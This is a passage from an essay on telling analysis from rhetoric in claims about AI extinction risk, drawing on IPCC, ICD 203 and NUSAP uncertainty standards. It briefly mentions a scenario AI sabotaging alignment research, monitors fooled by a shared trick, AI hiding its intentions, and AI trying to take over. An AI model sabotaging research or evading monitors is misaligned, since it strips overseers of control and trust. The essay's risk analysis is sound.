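Early signs let people check a scenario before its ending would happen. The project said it would watch coding uplift, time horizons and revenue. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the larger of them had at least $50 billion. These signs track the speed of AI progress. An AI sabotaging alignment research, as OpenBrain's does, would be more relevant to the extinction ending. Companies can test for that, and finding it would be much more alarming than high revenue.

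Authors also need to revise a scenario when events differ from it. The AI Futures Project does this openly and has moved its dates both later and earlier. It checks whether events are roughly on track and, if so, speeds up or slows down its forecast to match. This works for a benchmark score that arrives late. But if China never merges its AI projects, or no company pulls ahead, changing the date won't fix the scenario, because later events depend on both developments. The authors would have to rewrite the plot from that point and check whether it still leads to the same two endings.

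## A test for telling analysis from rhetoric

Most people who read Hubinger's post, or a column mocking it, won't check a timeline model or wait for a revised scenario. They need a few questions they can ask about any claim about AI extinction, alarming or reassuring. Experts haven't agreed on a set. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that no standard method exists for producing a p(doom), and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap for formal risk models. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers to model risk with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term, and experts disagree about which methods qualify.

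Climate scientists, American intelligence analysts and Dutch environmental researchers have been grading uncertain claims for much longer, and their written standards cover much of what a reader needs to tell analysis from rhetoric.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. Suppose you have tossed one coin 10,000 times and got heads about half the time, and a magician has just pulled a second coin from his pocket. You might give each a 50% chance of landing heads. Ten heads in a row would hardly change your estimate for the first coin, but you would quickly give up your estimate for the second.

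A p(doom) usually gives only the likelihood. Axios reports that inside AI laboratories, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A speaker who uses it that way is expressing low confidence as a likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tells its authors not to do this. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn them against writing "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Authors rate their confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. They should give a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. Where scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence, explain which factors matter and say what to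 watch.

Under that rule, hardly anyone could publish a p(doom). Intelligence analysts can't be so strict, because governments often need a judgement while the evidence is thin. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in that judgement, in separate sentences so that readers don't confuse them. The directive dates from 2007. Congress had demanded better standards after the September 11 attacks and the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University.

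If Hubinger's confidence was low, he could have followed these rules by adding one sentence: "I have low confidence in this estimate because nobody has built a superintelligence."

Verbal probabilities can't replace numbers here, because even official scales define them differently. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but only "unlikely" under the IPCC's scale, where "very unlikely" means 10% or less.

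### The pedigree of a number

The most detailed of these standards is NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz proposed in 1990. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three give the figure, what it measures and its range. Assessment is an expert's opinion of how reliable the figure is, and pedigree is a set of scores for the process that produced it.

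van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, tried it on an estimate of the polluting vapours that paint released in the Netherlands in 1998. The total was 52,000 tonnes, give or take 15%. Some of the inputs came from sales statistics and others from experts' guesses, so an expert scored each from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on four criteria. The first two rows below are from that exercise. The last two apply the same scale roughly to figures about AI, and other people might score them a point higher or lower.

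| Figure | Measures the right thing | Data | Method | Independent check | Average (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Thinner used with industrial paint | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| LEAP's 0.3% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hubinger's "more than 10%" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both AI figures are educated guesses, so each scores 1 for data, and nobody can compare either with an independent measurement. LEAP gains two points because its organisers put a fixed question to a panel. Hubinger's figure matches the guess about thinner only because it directly addresses the event people want to know about. The lowest score in a row is therefore often more informative than the average. Scores also depend on how the figure is used. Anyone who quoted LEAP's 0.3% as the chance of extinction would have to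 lower its first score to 1 or 2.

NUSAP also helps readers decide what to check first, because a weak guess matters much less if the total barely depends on it. The worst problem in the paint estimate was the assumed share of polluting solvents in imported paint, a weak guess that strongly affected the total.

### The eight questions

1. Is the outcome defined and dated? Without a definition and a date, two people can give the same number and mean different things. It also matters what the probability is counted over. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that an AI system can look safe if you count harm per interaction and dangerous if you count harm per year. One serious harm in ten million conversations sounds negligible, but a billion conversations would produce about 100. LEAP's question passes, because it names a death toll and three dates. *Large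 language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the undated question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to AI models word for word, so the 10% in its title has no deadline.

2. Are the causal steps named? An argument for extinction has to explain why people couldn't stop the harm and why no group of survivors held out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, pass without giving any probability. They separate the first failure from its spread, the failure to intervene and the failure to recover, and insist that each link needs its own argument. "It will be smarter than us, so we will die" fails. "We'll just unplug it" fails too, because it leaves out how people would notice the danger in time. The steps needn't start with an accident. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) warns that event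 trees assume a clear trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

3. What evidence bears on each step? Strong evidence for one step can make a whole chain feel solid, which is why the IPCC's authors grade their certainty about a cause separately from their certainty about its effect. The trial of whether AI helped people with laboratory work is a good example of evidence about one step. Someone who cites the 2026 break-ins as proof that AI will exterminate us fails this question, and so does someone who cites a chatbot's silly mistake as proof that it can't.

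4. Does the argument allow for steps that depend on each other? Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together, as they did at Browns Ferry. An analyst fails by multiplying the failure rates of several AI monitors without asking whether one trick could fool them all. Murray and colleagues do better in their model of cyberattacks. They asked experts how likely each stage was to succeed given that the previous stage had.

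5. Is there a range, and a statement of what would change it? *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit they must also state whether they registered this in advance, since otherwise they could move the goalposts. "We would have called the model dangerous if it had passed two of these five tests" is a good answer. Anthropic's staff survey on automated research fails, because no set of answers could have shown that the chance was very low.

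6. Which earlier events should we see if the claim is right? They should be events that the other side doesn't expect. *AI 2027* passes on the speed of progress, since it predicted test scores and revenues that many readers thought absurd. A pessimist fails by treating an AI's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Sceptics make the same mistake if they dismiss every new ability as mere imitation.

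7. Which decision does it inform? ICD 203 tells analysts to address what their findings mean for the people who will use them. The forecast of how far DNA screening and better safeguards on AI models would reduce the risk of epidemics passes easily, because a legislator could use it. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's warning didn't answer "the most essential question", which is what people are supposed to do about it. A warning without advice can still be true, so a failure here counts against its usefulness and not its accuracy.

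8. Has anyone independent been able to check it? The checker needs to see the evidence and should have no stake in the answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in risk modelling depends on independent evaluation, with different levels of disclosure so that checkers can do their work. A forecast passes if strangers can run its code. A company that says its secret tests show its model is safe fails, and so does an employee who says that secret tests show it will kill us.

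Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because a claim can do well on seven questions and still be worthless if nobody has evidence for the step that matters most.

### Five specimens

The table's example of a confident dismissal is *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a reply to Hubinger that the computer scientist Cal Newport published the day after Coxon resigned. Newport wrote that he doesn't believe AI agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and create existential risk. Hubinger's column includes his follow-up remarks about superintelligence.

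| Question | Hubinger's post | Newport's dismissal | *AI 2027* | LEAP's catastrophe question | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | Yes | Partly: no date | Yes | Yes, though "caused by AI" is vague | Yes: yearly losses in dollars |
| Causal steps | Partly: how superintelligence arises, not how it kills | Partly: how agents work, not why they can't become superintelligent | Yes | Partly: in forecasters' written reasons | Yes |
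| Evidence for each | Partly: on the lack of a plan | Little | Good on speed, weak on extinction | Partly: in forecasters' written reasons | Partly: mostly judgement about AI's effect |
| Dependence | No | No | Partly | Partly: separate figures for slow and rapid progress | Yes, between stages of an attack |
| Range and what would change it | No: a minimum only | No | For dates, not for extinction | Partly: faster progress raises it | Yes |
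| Earlier events | Partly: AI builds its successors | None for extinction | Yes, mostly about speed | Partly: a smaller harm event | Yes: scores on hacking tests |
| Decision | None stated | Yes: stop building one type of agent | Yes: whether to slow down | Partly: whether speed adds risk | Partly: which risks to tackle first |
| Independent check | No | Partly | Yes, for the dates | Partly: not for the forecast itself | Partly: outside experts reviewed it |

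Hubinger did better than many of his critics allow, because he named an outcome and a deadline, which many p(doom) figures lack. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Since he leads the company's alignment research, this is good evidence for one step of the argument. His figure of "more than 10%" is the weakest part, because someone who thinks extinction is 12% likely and someone who thinks it is 90% likely could both agree with it. It touches six of the seven bands in ICD 203's probability scale.

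Newport's reply is harder to mark because most of it isn't a dismissal. He thinks agents are dangerous if companies equip them with hacking tools, remove their safeguards and leave them running for days without supervision, and he wants companies to stop making such agents more powerful. This advice is clearer than Hubinger's. Newport adds that stopping would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost none of their projected revenue, but he gives no figures.

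He offers much less on extinction. His reason is that language models' abilities are more uneven and limited than people think, but he doesn't name a limit that would stop them from becoming superintelligent. He assumes Hubinger was probably talking about agents like those in the summer's break-ins, but Hubinger had said he was worried about AI building its own successors. The words "on their own" also leave out an important case, since companies may combine language models with other systems.

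Newport does cite one measurement, OpenAI's scan of tens of millions of records of coding agents at work, which found no severe incidents. He uses it only to show that ordinary coding agents are fairly safe, and it is decent evidence for that. But if OpenAI checked 30 million records, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in ten million, or about 100 severe incidents per billion records. The scan also can't show whether a much more capable AI would try to take over.

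It is fair to ask Newport for evidence even though Hubinger is the one predicting a catastrophe. Anyone who says that AI won't kill everyone is claiming that survival is almost certain, and a claim of near-certainty needs support whether it predicts survival or extinction. The IPCC similarly advises its authors to consider reporting the chance of surviving as well as the chance of dying, because readers react differently to the two.

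The forecasts about coding and research in *AI 2027* easily pass the test for analysis, even where they were wrong, but its extinction ending doesn't. Readers should treat that ending as a possibility its authors take seriously, and shouldn't find it more credible because the earlier chapters came close to the truth.

LEAP's question seems the best defined of the five, but its wording is still ambiguous. The panel had to forecast catastrophes caused directly by AI. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity, forecasters could disagree about whether AI had caused the deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI, because they thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster, while others disagreed. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this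 century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Experts' forecasts may differ partly because they interpret "caused by AI" differently.

The cybercrime model by Murray and colleagues gets the best marks, but anyone who quoted its dollar losses to support a p(doom) would fail the first question. It also has gaps that good marks can hide. It assumes attackers can get round an AI's safeguards and doesn't model how defenders would respond. Its experts estimated average damage, although rare and extreme attacks might account for much of the harm. Murray and colleagues suggest decision-makers might prefer to know the chance of losses above some amount, but they think the present results can help rank risks.

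### What the test can't settle

Passing or failing these questions doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Someone who runs into a theatre shouting "fire" fails every question, giving no range and no causal steps, but may be right, so the audience should still look for smoke. Nate Silver's forecast of Trump's chances passed most of them, with a clear outcome, six named stages and an early check at each, but it was probably far too low.

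Readers also shouldn't judge a short post as if it contained everything the author knows. Hubinger had already written a long essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues. He thanks 19 people for their help and says early on that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". One reader replied that the way developers built today's AI is evidence about the hard part of the problem, because intelligence hasn't always turned out to look like ruthless optimisation. People can make progress on that disagreement. Anyone who wants to judge Hubinger's reasons should read the essay, though its existence doesn't make "more than 10%" a measurement.

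Some early warnings can't meet the standard yet. An engineer who worried about the space shuttle's O-rings in 1985 couldn't have given a reliable probability of disaster, but could have pointed to the eroded rings, explained how hot gas might burn through, and asked NASA to find the cause before the next launch. Official standards allow warnings like this. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. IPCC guidance allows low-confidence findings in areas of major concern, with a careful explanation of why they are included. Someone with an early warning about AI can likewise say what nobody knows yet and what evidence to collect first.

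Ball, who would rather challenge the industry's framing than argue about probabilities, might object to this test. The questions don't help anyone decide which dangers deserve attention, and if the public asked them only about extinction claims, it would be letting the industry choose the subject. But they work just as well for claims that AI will destroy jobs or cure cancer.

### The five-minute version

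1. Write down what would happen, to how many people and by when. If you can't, you don't yet have a claim to judge.
2. Find the step you doubt most between today's AI and that outcome, and look for evidence about that step alone.
3. Ask what would change the author's mind, and whether anyone could observe it before the disaster.
4. Find out whether somebody without a stake in the answer has seen the evidence.
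5. Imagine the same quality of argument for the opposite conclusion. If you would reject it, don't accept this one.

If the claim fails at the first two steps, leave your own estimate where it was, whether the claim was alarming or reassuring.
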